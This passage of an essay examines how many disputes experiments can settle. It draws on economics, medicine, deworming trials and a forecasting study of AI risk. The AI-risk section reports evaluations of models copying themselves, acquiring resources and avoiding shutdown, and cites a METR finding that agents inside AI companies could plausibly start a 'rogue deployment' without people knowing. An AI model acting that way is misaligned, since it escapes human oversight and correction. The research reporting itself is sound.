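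Career concerns are one possible explanation. Among central-bank authors who later changed jobs or rank within central banking, those who had reported larger effects on output tended to do better. Authors whose estimated peak effect was one standard deviation larger gained, on average, about 0.6 of a rank more, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist. But this sample has only 27 people, and the association is no longer significant when the sample includes authors with no recorded career change. Researchers at the German Bundesbank, whose leaders publicly opposed the euro area's bond purchases, found smaller effects on output than academics did. This is a further hint that career concerns matter, but it rests on only two papers.

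Managers also have opportunities to influence the work. Nine of the 24 central banks that answered a survey said that management reviews every research paper before release, though Fabo and colleagues note that these reviews may simply improve the papers. A more innocent explanation is that people who believe in economic policy go to work for central banks, while doubters stay in universities. Fabo and colleagues have no evidence either way on this, but they do have evidence against two other explanations: the two groups' papers appeared in journals of similar standing, and the gap remained after adjusting for the type of economic model.

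Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reply that a few very large estimates produce much of the gap. When they used a median regression, which gives extreme values less weight than ordinary regression does, the gap in the peak effect on output shrank from 0.16 to 0.06 points for each 1% of GDP that a central bank spent on assets, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The findings about adjectives and careers held up. Fabo and colleagues (2023) defend the large estimates as the work of credible researchers, much of it in good journals. Two of the five papers with the largest peak effects on output had 741 and 316 citations, and prominent central bankers had quoted several of the others. Fabo and colleagues also found that the gap was positive at every point in the distribution, although mostly not significant.

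A high citation count is a good reason to keep a paper in a study of what central bankers report and what the public hears, but a much weaker reason to believe the paper's estimate, since central bankers may quote a study because they like its answer. It is also hard to find a disinterested judge. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the 54 studies while they worked at the Bank of England, and three of the four researchers on the other side held central-bank posts. Fabo and colleagues say it remains unclear whose findings are closer to the truth.

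Research from 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on simulation. In a Reserve Bank of New Zealand note, Chipeniuk, Kolasa and colleagues (2025) conclude from a model that the country's asset purchases supported output and inflation during the pandemic. Adrian, Erceg and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomic and Fiscal Consequences of Quantitative Easing*, use a model to compare the effects of purchases in deep and shallow slumps. In a deep slump, purchases worth 10% of GDP raise output considerably and reduce the ratio of public debt to GDP by about 7% after thirty quarters, while government spending that produces the same path of output raises the ratio by 3%. In a shallow slump, the benefits are smaller, and the economy may overheat if it recovers sooner than expected.

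Marcin Kolasa and Jesper Lindé worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. More importantly, Adrian and colleagues set their model's parameters so that purchases would have fairly modest effects compared with those in earlier empirical studies. The model can show what would follow if those effects were right, but it cannot confirm them. The researchers acknowledge in their own conference slides that people still question the effect on inflation and output.

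The newest disagreement is about what the programmes cost. Adrian and colleagues find that a reasonably sized programme is unlikely to worsen the combined finances of the government and central bank. d'Avernas, Hubert de Fraisse and colleagues (2026), in *The Fiscal Cost of Quantitative Easing*, stress that the purchases shift interest-rate risk onto taxpayers, and that governments must cover any losses with taxes that distort the economy. The two positions are partly compatible, because d'Avernas and colleagues accept that purchases can support activity. But the net cost depends on how much extra activity the purchases produce, which is the original dispute.

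### What a dollar of government spending does

The *fiscal multiplier* is the change in output for each extra dollar of government spending. If a government spends another $1 billion and output rises by $800 million, the multiplier is 0.8. A value below 1 means the extra public spending has displaced some private activity. An $800 billion stimulus package would add $480 billion to output if the multiplier were 0.6, and $1.2 trillion if it were 1.5.

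Ramey (2019), in *Ten Years after the Financial Crisis*, was surprised to find that most estimates of the average multiplier lie between 0.6 and 1, though some economic circumstances produce values outside that range. The evidence behind this apparent agreement is thin. Robert Barro and Charles Redlick estimated a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.7 from American defence spending. Nakamura and Steinsson explain that nearly all of the information behind that estimate came from the two world wars and, to a lesser extent, the Korean War. When Barro and Redlick used only later data, the margin of error included every remotely plausible value.

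Wars are useful for estimating the government spending multiplier because recessions didn't cause them, but wars also affect output in other ways. Patriotism may have led people to work more, which would make the multiplier look too large. Rationing and price controls probably held private activity down, which would make it look too small. Barro and Redlick think patriotism mattered more, while Robert Hall thinks the controls did. Settling this would require knowing how Americans would have behaved in a Second World War without rationing.

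Olivier Blanchard and Roberto Perotti instead looked for changes in spending that recent data on taxes, spending and output could not predict. They found that output eventually rose by as much as 1.29 times the initial rise in spending. But companies and households often hear about military spending long before it happens, so they may already expect a change that the statistics don't predict. The margins of error were also so wide that the results could rule out few interesting hypotheses.

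Governments most want to know the multiplier for a deep recession in which interest rates are already near zero. In normal times a central bank may respond to extra spending by raising rates, which cancels some of the effect. If the bank leaves rates near zero, the effect is much larger in New Keynesian models, in which prices adjust slowly and demand affects output. In neoclassical models the multiplier is small either way. According to Nakamura and Steinsson, most of the more credible national estimates lie between 0.5 and 1. That range is consistent with both kinds of model.

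### From California to the whole country

Regional data offer many more cases. When the United States builds up its military, spending rises much more in California than in Illinois, because the factories that make military equipment are unevenly distributed. Nakamura and Steinsson found that each dollar by which California's spending rose more than Illinois's went with about $1.50 of extra output in California, also relative to Illinois. Other regional studies have used windfalls in state pension funds, errors in population estimates that affected federal grants, and crackdowns on Italian towns that the Mafia had infiltrated. Their estimates cluster between $1.50 and $2 of relative output per dollar of relative spending.

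A multiplier of about 1.5 estimated by comparing states doesn't imply that the national multiplier is also about 1.5. Suppose the country consists of two states of equal size, and the federal government spends an extra $100 per person in California and nothing in Illinois. In one case, output per person rises by $150 in California and doesn't change in Illinois. In another, the central bank raises interest rates and the government raises taxes to pay for the spending, which lowers output by $45 per person in both states. Output per person then rises by $105 in California and falls by $45 in Illinois. The gap between the states is $150 in both cases, but the national multiplier is 1.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

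The difference between the states is $150 in both worlds, so a regional study would report a multiplier of 1.5 in both. But the national multiplier is 1.5 in the first world and only 0.6 in the second. In general, if $m$ is the regional multiplier and each dollar of national spending reduces output by $c$ through interest rates, taxes and anything else that affects all states alike, then

$$\text{national multiplier} = m - c.$$

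Comparing the states removes $c$, along with the recessions and booms that confuse the national data. This makes the regional estimate credible, but $c$ is part of what the national question is about. Researchers can't recover $c$ by checking whether Illinois lost $45, because they would first have to know what Illinois would have produced without the military build-up, which is the same identification problem they face with the national data.

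Trade and migration between states also make the regional figure a less reliable guide to the nation. If Californians spend some of their new income on goods from Illinois, both states gain, and the figure is too low because the comparison misses the gain they share. If workers move from Illinois to California, output rises in California and falls in Illinois, and the figure is too high because the difference between the states can be large even if the country has gained nothing.

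Nakamura and Steinsson use the regional figure to choose between models, not to answer the national question directly. This tests a mechanism instead of a whole policy. A large regional multiplier suggests that output responds strongly to demand, and models with that feature also predict a large national multiplier when interest rates do not react. The regional figure is therefore useful evidence about recessions with rates near zero. But a debater who rejects the models can accept the regional figure without accepting the conclusion.

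### A thousand dollars each in rural Kenya

Researchers have randomized a stimulus, though not for a whole country. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-time payments of about $1,000 that the charity GiveDirectly made to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. The transfers alone therefore cost over $10 million. The experiment covered 653 villages, and poor households in about half of them received the money. At the programme's height, the transfers equalled more than 15% of the area's yearly output.

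The researchers also varied how much money reached each neighbourhood. In some groups of villages, a random two-thirds received transfers, and in others only one-third did. This let the researchers measure the effect on people who received nothing, by comparing unpaid villages that had many paid neighbours with unpaid villages that had few. A trial that only compared paid villages with unpaid ones would give a biased estimate if recipients spent their money in the unpaid villages next door.

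That effect was large. Recipients spent more, local businesses sold more, and households that received no transfer also became better off, while prices rose by only about 0.1%. Egger and colleagues added up the gains and estimated a local multiplier of about 2.5, with a wide margin of error. A later study of the same villages, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker and colleagues, 2025), collected records of more than 100,000 births and found 48% fewer deaths before age one in recipient households, although mortality largely returned to its earlier level once the money ran out.

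This is probably the best experimental evidence on any multiplier, and it settles a leaf claim about cash in that part of Kenya fairly well. But the money came from foreign donors, so no Kenyan paid higher taxes for it, and the area was too small for the central bank to change interest rates. In the formula above, $c$ was close to zero by design. The households also had few savings, and local shops and mills could serve more customers without hiring many people. Both are less true of a rich country near full employment.

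In the United States, a national version with a shock worth 15% of output would cost more than $4 trillion and provide only one observation. Randomizing across countries would require dozens of governments to set their budgets by lottery.

### Thirty years take thirty years

Researchers can, at least in principle, raise more money for an experiment or get permission to run it, but they cannot shorten the wait for long-term effects. A study of how a school programme affects earnings at the age of forty could get a more precise answer by recruiting more children and paying more researchers, but a child who is ten now will not be forty for thirty years. By then, the economy may have changed a great deal since the programme began.

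Researchers can shorten the wait by using a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine many of them. Suppose that a trial has just tested a job-training programme, and the question is how much it will raise earnings over nine years. The method needs a second set of data, on people outside the trial, that records both early outcomes $S$ (such as employment in each of the first six quarters) and the long-term outcome $Y$. From these data, the researchers estimate

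$$h(s) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid S = s),$$

which is the average long-term outcome of people whose early outcomes were $s$. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the trial and take the difference between the treated group $T$ and the control group $C$:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in T} \hat{h}(S_i) - \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i \in C} \hat{h}(S_i).$$

In the simplest case, the only surrogate is whether someone has a job after eighteen months. Suppose older records show that people with a job at that point went on to earn $180,000 over nine years, while those without one earned $80,000. If the training raises the share with jobs from 40% to 50%, the index predicts an average gain of one-tenth of the $100,000 difference, or $10,000 per person.

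The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the trial assigned treatment at random, or as good as random, which researchers can arrange. The second is that early outcomes predict later ones in the same way in both sets of data, so records from the 1990s may mislead if the job market has changed. The third, and most demanding, is that the early measures capture everything about the treatment that matters later, so that among people with the same early outcomes, those who received the treatment do no better or worse in the long run than those who didn't.

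The third assumption can fail in either direction. If the training also taught bookkeeping, which led to promotions in the fifth year, the index would leave out that gain. The index might instead be too high, because people who found jobs by themselves may have been more ambitious than those who didn't, and their ambition would account for some of the $100,000. Placing an unambitious person in a job would then bring less than the index predicts.

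Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme for welfare recipients, using nine years of employment data. With only the first six quarters of data, the index would have predicted the nine-year effect on employment accurately, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. The estimate is more precise because it ignores random variation in the later years. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that about 95% of the time, an index based on 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as measuring the effect on day 63.

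These are good results, but both come from using early values of a variable to predict its later values. They can also only cover treatments whose long-term effects people have already observed. Nobody can validate a thirty-year index on a programme less than thirty years old, and success with job training is weak evidence that an index will predict the effects of a treatment that works in a different way.

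The standard example of a misleading surrogate comes from medicine. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that made the heartbeat more regular. In a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats (Echt and colleagues, 1991). The drugs also affected the heart in a way that the surrogate, heartbeat regularity, did not measure. If a debater proposed a surrogate index as the test, an opponent who expected to lose would attack the third assumption, often with good reason.

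### Deworming, twenty years later

Researchers waited to see the long-term effects in one famous case, a programme that gave deworming pills to pupils at 75 primary schools in western Kenya, where more than nine in ten children had intestinal worms or a related infection. A third of the schools started in 1998, another third in 1999, and the rest in 2001. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, found that absence from school fell by about a quarter.

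The researchers kept tracking the pupils as they grew up and moved away. In *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021) effectively traced 84% of the people they tried to find. Those from the earlier schools, who had received two to three more years of treatment, spent 14% more as adults and earned 13% more per hour. Because the pills are cheap, Hamory and colleagues put the annual return at 37% or more. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker and colleagues, 2023) found that the children of those treated for longer were 22% less likely to die before the age of five.

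Researchers disagree about whether deworming children raises their earnings two decades later. In a Cochrane review of trials from many countries, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues (2019) found that treating all the children in an area had little or no effect on their average haemoglobin, growth or school performance. Sceptics ask how deworming could raise earnings if it barely changes health or learning. Supporters answer that most of those trials took place where fewer children had serious infections, so the average hides large benefits for some. They add that Croke and colleagues found gains in weight when they combined the trials differently.

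Both sides are arguing over surrogates. An index built from haemoglobin and test scores would have predicted almost no effect on earnings. Either deworming raised earnings in a way those measures miss, such as through energy, attendance or moving to a city, or the earnings result is partly luck. We can't tell which from the follow-up alone. Its estimates for consumption and hourly earnings were significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Under the most favourable effect size, such a result is at most about seven times as likely as it would be if deworming did nothing. Someone who initially thought a lasting effect was 5% likely should therefore end no higher than 26%, while someone who began at 60% might reach 91%.

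Each side can find further arguments in the study's details. Miguel and Kremer assigned schools from an alphabetical list, which is close to random assignment but not the same. The gains appeared mainly among men and among those who had been older at the time, which could reflect how deworming works or could be chance. Heavy flooding in 1998 may have made infections unusually severe, in which case the result could hold for those schools but not for most others. Aiken and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the original data and confirmed some of the 2004 findings, but found errors that weakened others. The two teams never agreed on how much of the attendance effect was secure.

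Donors have still had to decide whether to fund deworming. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has counted only 13% of the measured long-term benefit in its calculations and has still recommended funding deworming in some places, because treating a child costs less than a dollar a year. A larger trial could test the effect on earnings properly, but it would have to leave infected children untreated for years, against the World Health Organization's recommendation, and would not produce results until the late 2040s.

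## What share of important disputes can be tested

Nobody seems to have counted how many important disputes can be tested. Only a count could show the share, because examples are easy to find of both disputes that experiments seem powerless to settle, such as the invasion of Cuba or the effect of bond purchases on output, and disputes that seem testable, such as those over bent starlight, shocked quartz and the injury rate of driverless cars. Researchers have counted some related things, including how many medical recommendations rest on trials and how many scientists changed their minds after testing a rival's theory.

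### What a count would need

Estimating this share requires a list of disputes compiled without regard to whether they can be tested. One option might be to list every factual claim on which the parties in a parliament disagreed during one year, then study a random sample more closely. This would be better than drawing on journals, which contain too many testable disputes because researchers mostly pursue questions on which they can get data, or on a collection of famous controversies, which would contain too few.

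Counting disputes also requires a rule for what makes one dispute. The safety of a reactor design could count as one dispute or a hundred, one for each pump and valve. Suppose every large question divides into ten claims, and a random 90% of all the claims have an affordable test. Only about 35% of the large questions ($0.9^{10}$) would then have a test for every claim.

The share also depends on how high a likelihood ratio must be for a test to count as decisive. In the dispute over the yearly risk of nuclear war, eighty years without one gave a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which is decisive if the threshold is 2 but not if it is 3.

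Any count of testable disputes has to specify how much money and time a test may take, what permission it may require, and the date of the count. The date matters because people counting in 2016 would have classed the dispute over driverless cars and injuries as untestable, since the cars had driven too few miles, while people counting in 2026 would not. Even with a fixed date, the people counting can assess only the tests they think of.

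### Twenty-two people look for a crux

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, made the most careful attempt to find good tests for a single large dispute. It brought together 22 participants who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. They published a version of the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

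Half of the participants were sceptics: nine "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts. The other half, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. At the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side did, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

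The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of even that change came from outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk that spring.

The main task was to find *cruxes*, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's forecasts for 2100. Organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. This was in effect a search for nominated experiments, although most candidates were events to wait for rather than tests someone could run.

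### Five per cent of the uncertainty

A ministry would value an answer by how much it improved a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured how much an answer would be likely to change a belief. One way to express uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when the probability $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest when it is one half. Suppose a crux has a probability $q$ of turning out "yes", and would move someone's forecast from $p$ to $p_1$ after a yes and to $p_0$ after a no. The share of the uncertainty that the person can expect the answer to remove is

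$$\frac{H(p) - q\,H(p_1) - (1-q)\,H(p_0)}{H(p)}.$$

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25% chance considers an event that is 20% likely to happen by 2030. If it happens, the forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The two results have to average out at the starting point, and they do:

$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% \approx 25\%.$$

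The entropy is 0.562 at the start and would be 0.232 after a yes or 0.608 after a no. The expected reduction is about 0.029, or 5% of the original uncertainty. A yes would be fairly strong evidence against catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1. But the answer is no four times in five, and a no has a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1 toward catastrophe, which leaves the participant slightly more worried.

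The example is about as strong as the best crux that the median concerned participant found. For the median sceptic, the best crux would remove nearly 10% of the uncertainty, though the sceptic had much less uncertainty to begin with. A typical crux of that strength would move a forecast of 1% up to 3.4% or down to 0.4%.

A decisive result would have to be far stronger. If both camps accepted the same likelihood ratios, evidence against catastrophe would have to reach about 25 to 1 to bring the concerned group's final median below 1%, and evidence for catastrophe would have to reach more than 800 to 1 to bring the sceptics' above 50%.

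The groups also often disagreed about what the evidence would mean. The table gives median forecasts for five of the candidate cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
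| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

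Economic growth would be the easiest of these to check, since statisticians will publish the figure anyway, but it would not change the median member's view in either group. Neither would a law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed, or AI systems writing review articles and popular apps on their own.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would watch five alignment researchers (including Rohin Shah, who suggested the experiment on the box), and the sceptics would watch other superforecasters. Relying on trusted people's judgement is sensible, but it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade them. It can also widen the disagreement. One concerned participant with a forecast of 30% would move to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to about 34% if they didn't, while a sceptic with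 a forecast of one in a billion wouldn't move in either case. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so they could expect to disagree more once they learned the result.

### One point out of twenty-three

The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and escape deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, no other question would reduce the disagreement more.

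Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, using the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change, but Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

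Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The published figure, 21.48, comes from reducing the original gap by 5.35%, the crux's score on a logarithmic scale. Either way, Blake and Yael can expect the answer to narrow their disagreement by about one point.

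The 5% figure is a share of one gap between two people, not the share of disputes that are testable. All the cruxes together could remove more than 5% of that gap. If ten cruxes each removed 5% of the remaining gap, about 60% of it would be left. But cruxes of this kind overlap, since if AI can copy itself, it can probably also write and deploy new AI systems, and the participants gave no forecasts for combinations of events.

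The effect was small partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since their possible later forecasts have to average 0.1%. The long time horizons were another obstacle. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the human population, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Observations up to 2030 can't do much to show which date is more accurate.

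### Whether the crux has an answer yet

The deadline for the METR question is more than four years away, but relevant evidence already exists. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

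In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. This is close to the event in the crux but doesn't clearly meet its wording, because agents that could plausibly start such a deployment might not be able to keep it going once people tried to shut it down.

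Participants had anticipated this difficulty. One sceptic, James, pointed out that the three abilities might appear only in a very weak form ("Yes, but only barely"), and that a finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants said that a positive finding would make them less worried, because it would mean that the evaluations were working. Nobody seems to have published a new poll of the 22, so we don't know whether any of them have changed their views. If METR eventually answers yes, Blake and Yael's forecasts imply that they will disagree more than they did in 2023.

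Some easier questions about AI already have answers, but the answers haven't shown which camp is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews an earlier contest, held in 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time of the review. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

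That result is only weak evidence that the experts, who were also the more worried group, had better judgment, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on risk by 2100. The organizers decided how many short-term questions to include, so the proportion here, 38 out of 172 or 22%, doesn't measure the share of questions about the future that are testable.

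### What doctors recommend

Medicine offers something closer to a proper count. Clinical guidelines are meant to cover the decisions that doctors actually face, so what they include doesn't depend entirely on what researchers found easy to study. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019, *JAMA*) counted how many of the 2,930 recommendations in American cardiology guidelines and 3,399 in European ones had the top grade of evidence, which requires several randomized trials or a meta-analysis of such trials.

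In the American guidelines, 8.5% of recommendations had that support. Another 50% had the middle grade, which covers a single randomized trial or studies without randomization, and 41.5% relied on expert opinion, case studies or usual practice. So somewhere between 8.5% and 58.5% of the recommendations had at least one randomized trial behind them. The top grade was no more common than in earlier versions of the guidelines.

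Cardiology is unusually well suited to experiments because it has millions of patients, outcomes such as death and heart attack that often occur within a few years, and companies with a strong reason to pay for trials. If only about one in twelve cardiology recommendations has the best support, we might expect very few foreign policy recommendations to have it.

However, the figure counts only trials that people have run, and many more might be possible. Some recommendations lack a trial because nobody doubts them, such as attempting resuscitation in cardiac arrest. Others concern old, cheap drugs that no company would profit from studying. Still others concern combinations of illnesses so rare that no hospital network could enrol enough patients. Only the rare combinations clearly belong among the questions that no affordable experiment can settle, and the grades don't distinguish them from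 the rest.

Top-grade evidence supported 14.2% of the European recommendations, a share about two-thirds higher than the American one. Heart disease is much the same in European and American patients, and both committees read the same international journals, so the gap probably has more to do with how the committees divide their advice into recommendations and apply the grades than with what researchers can test. Even within one specialty, then, the share depends heavily on which committee writes the recommendations.

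### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

A question may also stay open after many people have tested it. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked each to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies such as pensions and health care.

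The teams produced over 1,200 estimates. Roughly a quarter were negative and statistically significant, about 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were not clearly different from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions in all, because some drew more than one. In 54 of these they rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they said the data could not test it. Two conclusions picked at random would agree only about 45% of the time.

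Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use, and found that these choices explained very little of the variation in the teams' results. The team members' expertise and prior beliefs also explained little. A judge who hired a single team would have received a clear answer and had no easy way to tell that another team would contradict it.

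In a count of testable disputes, this one would easily meet the cost requirement, since the data already existed. It would fail the requirement that a test be decisive, but only someone who commissioned more than one analysis would know that. Counting every claim that researchers had tested would therefore overstate how many disputes are testable. The problem should be smaller for randomized experiments, because randomization reduces the need for analysts to choose what to adjust for. The immigration data were observational, like most evidence about policy.

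### Scientists who agreed on a test

Adversarial collaborations like the Cogitate study avoid some of this trouble because the rivals agree on the method. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants in such projects what happened. In spring 2022 they found 18 projects, including two nearly complete and one that had broken down. Of the 87 scholars involved, 29 replied, from 13 projects.

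About 34% of respondents said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponents had changed their views too little. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

These results may partly reflect stubbornness, but the participants may also have had good reason not to change their minds entirely. An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone do so, and thought the results hadn't called for it because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. If each theory holds under different conditions, the right response to a good experiment is to narrow both theories. Such a result would be awkward for a debate judge who has to name one winner.

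The sample is biased in both directions as a guide to how many disputes are testable. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so disputes in which the two sides could not agree on a test are missing. But scholars who suspect that their theory would fail may refuse to take part, as Isch and colleagues point out, and that would remove some of the disputes that a test could settle most clearly. The 18 projects are also a tiny fraction of the disputes in science over the same decades, and we can't tell from the search whether the others lacked a test or merely lacked willing participants.

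A recent collaboration had a more encouraging result. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *PNAS*, June 2026) is about a dispute over why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture of a crowd. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims, organized the disagreements and proposed initial experimental designs. The researchers refined these into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities.

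Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the convergence may be due to the experiments rather than the AI. But if language models do make tests easier to design, it may become practical to test disputes that nobody had thought worth the effort.

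Philip Tetlock worked on this study, the survey of collaborators and the project on AI risk, so differences in enthusiasm for the method are unlikely to explain why one pair of camps converged and another hardly moved. The subject of the dispute is a better explanation, because researchers can show faces to as many volunteers as they can pay and get answers within minutes.

### Disputes that last

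All of this evidence comes from disputes that were still unresolved when someone studied them, which makes untestable questions look more common than they are. If a cheap test can settle a dispute, somebody usually runs it and the dispute drops out of the sample, while disputes that no test can settle remain for decades.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that new disputes arise at a steady rate, and that a fraction $f$ of them are testable and last $T_1$ years on average, while the others last $T_2$ years. At any moment, the testable share of live disputes is

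$$\frac{f\,T_1}{f\,T_1 + (1-f)\,T_2}.$$

If 90% of new disputes are testable and last one year, and the other 10% last fifty years, then testable disputes make up $0.9/(0.9+5)$, or about 15%, of the disputes that are live at any given time. A survey of live disputes would therefore suggest that experiments can settle few disputes, although they settle 90% of those that arise. A survey of textbooks would overstate the testable share, because textbooks mostly contain questions that somebody has answered.

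In its summary of the AI-risk project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if there were one, they would already disagree less. This is convincing for questions that someone could have answered already, but less so for questions whose answers lie in the future, and the full report contains a counterexample. Alice gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both think it 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They differ because Alice gives the transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By the report's measure, waiting until 2030 would remove 99% of their disagreement. A single question could therefore resolve most of a large disagreement, although the project's 22 participants looked for such a question and didn't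 find one.

Disputes also last for reasons unrelated to testability. Perhaps nobody has thought of the test or paid for it, or the people who could run it would rather not know the answer. The argument over minority faces continued until Mellers and colleagues tested it. A list of current disputes will therefore include some that an affordable experiment could end. Offering money for the best proposal might be a good way to find them.

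Whether to correct for this selection depends on what the number is for. Someone who wants to know how much of the world experiments can explain should count every question that arises, including those settled within an afternoon. Someone planning to use AI debate to advise a government should probably count only the questions still in dispute, because officials don't need a debate about something they can look up. With the figures above, tests would work for 90% of all questions that arise and 15% of those still in dispute.

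### Why a fraction from one field doesn't carry over

How many questions a field can test depends on how many independent cases it has, how large the effects are, how soon the outcomes appear and what people will permit. These factors differ between fields by many orders of magnitude. A heart trial can enrol 10,000 patients, while people who study recessions or nuclear rivalries have a few dozen cases. The best available figure, perhaps the 8.5% from cardiology, is therefore a poor basis for even a rough estimate in economics or defence.

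A statistician might try to adjust for this by sorting questions into types, measuring the testable share of each type in medicine, and weighting the types by how common they are in the new field. That could work for questions such as whether a reminder letter gets people to pay their taxes, since testing the letter resembles a drug trial in every way that matters. It fails for types of question that don't arise in medicine, such as how well a tactic will work against a rival army that studies it and adapts to defeat it.

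The published fractions also measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The cardiology figure is a share of recommendations, the 34% is a share of scholars who answered a survey, and the 5% is a share of the gap between two forecasts.

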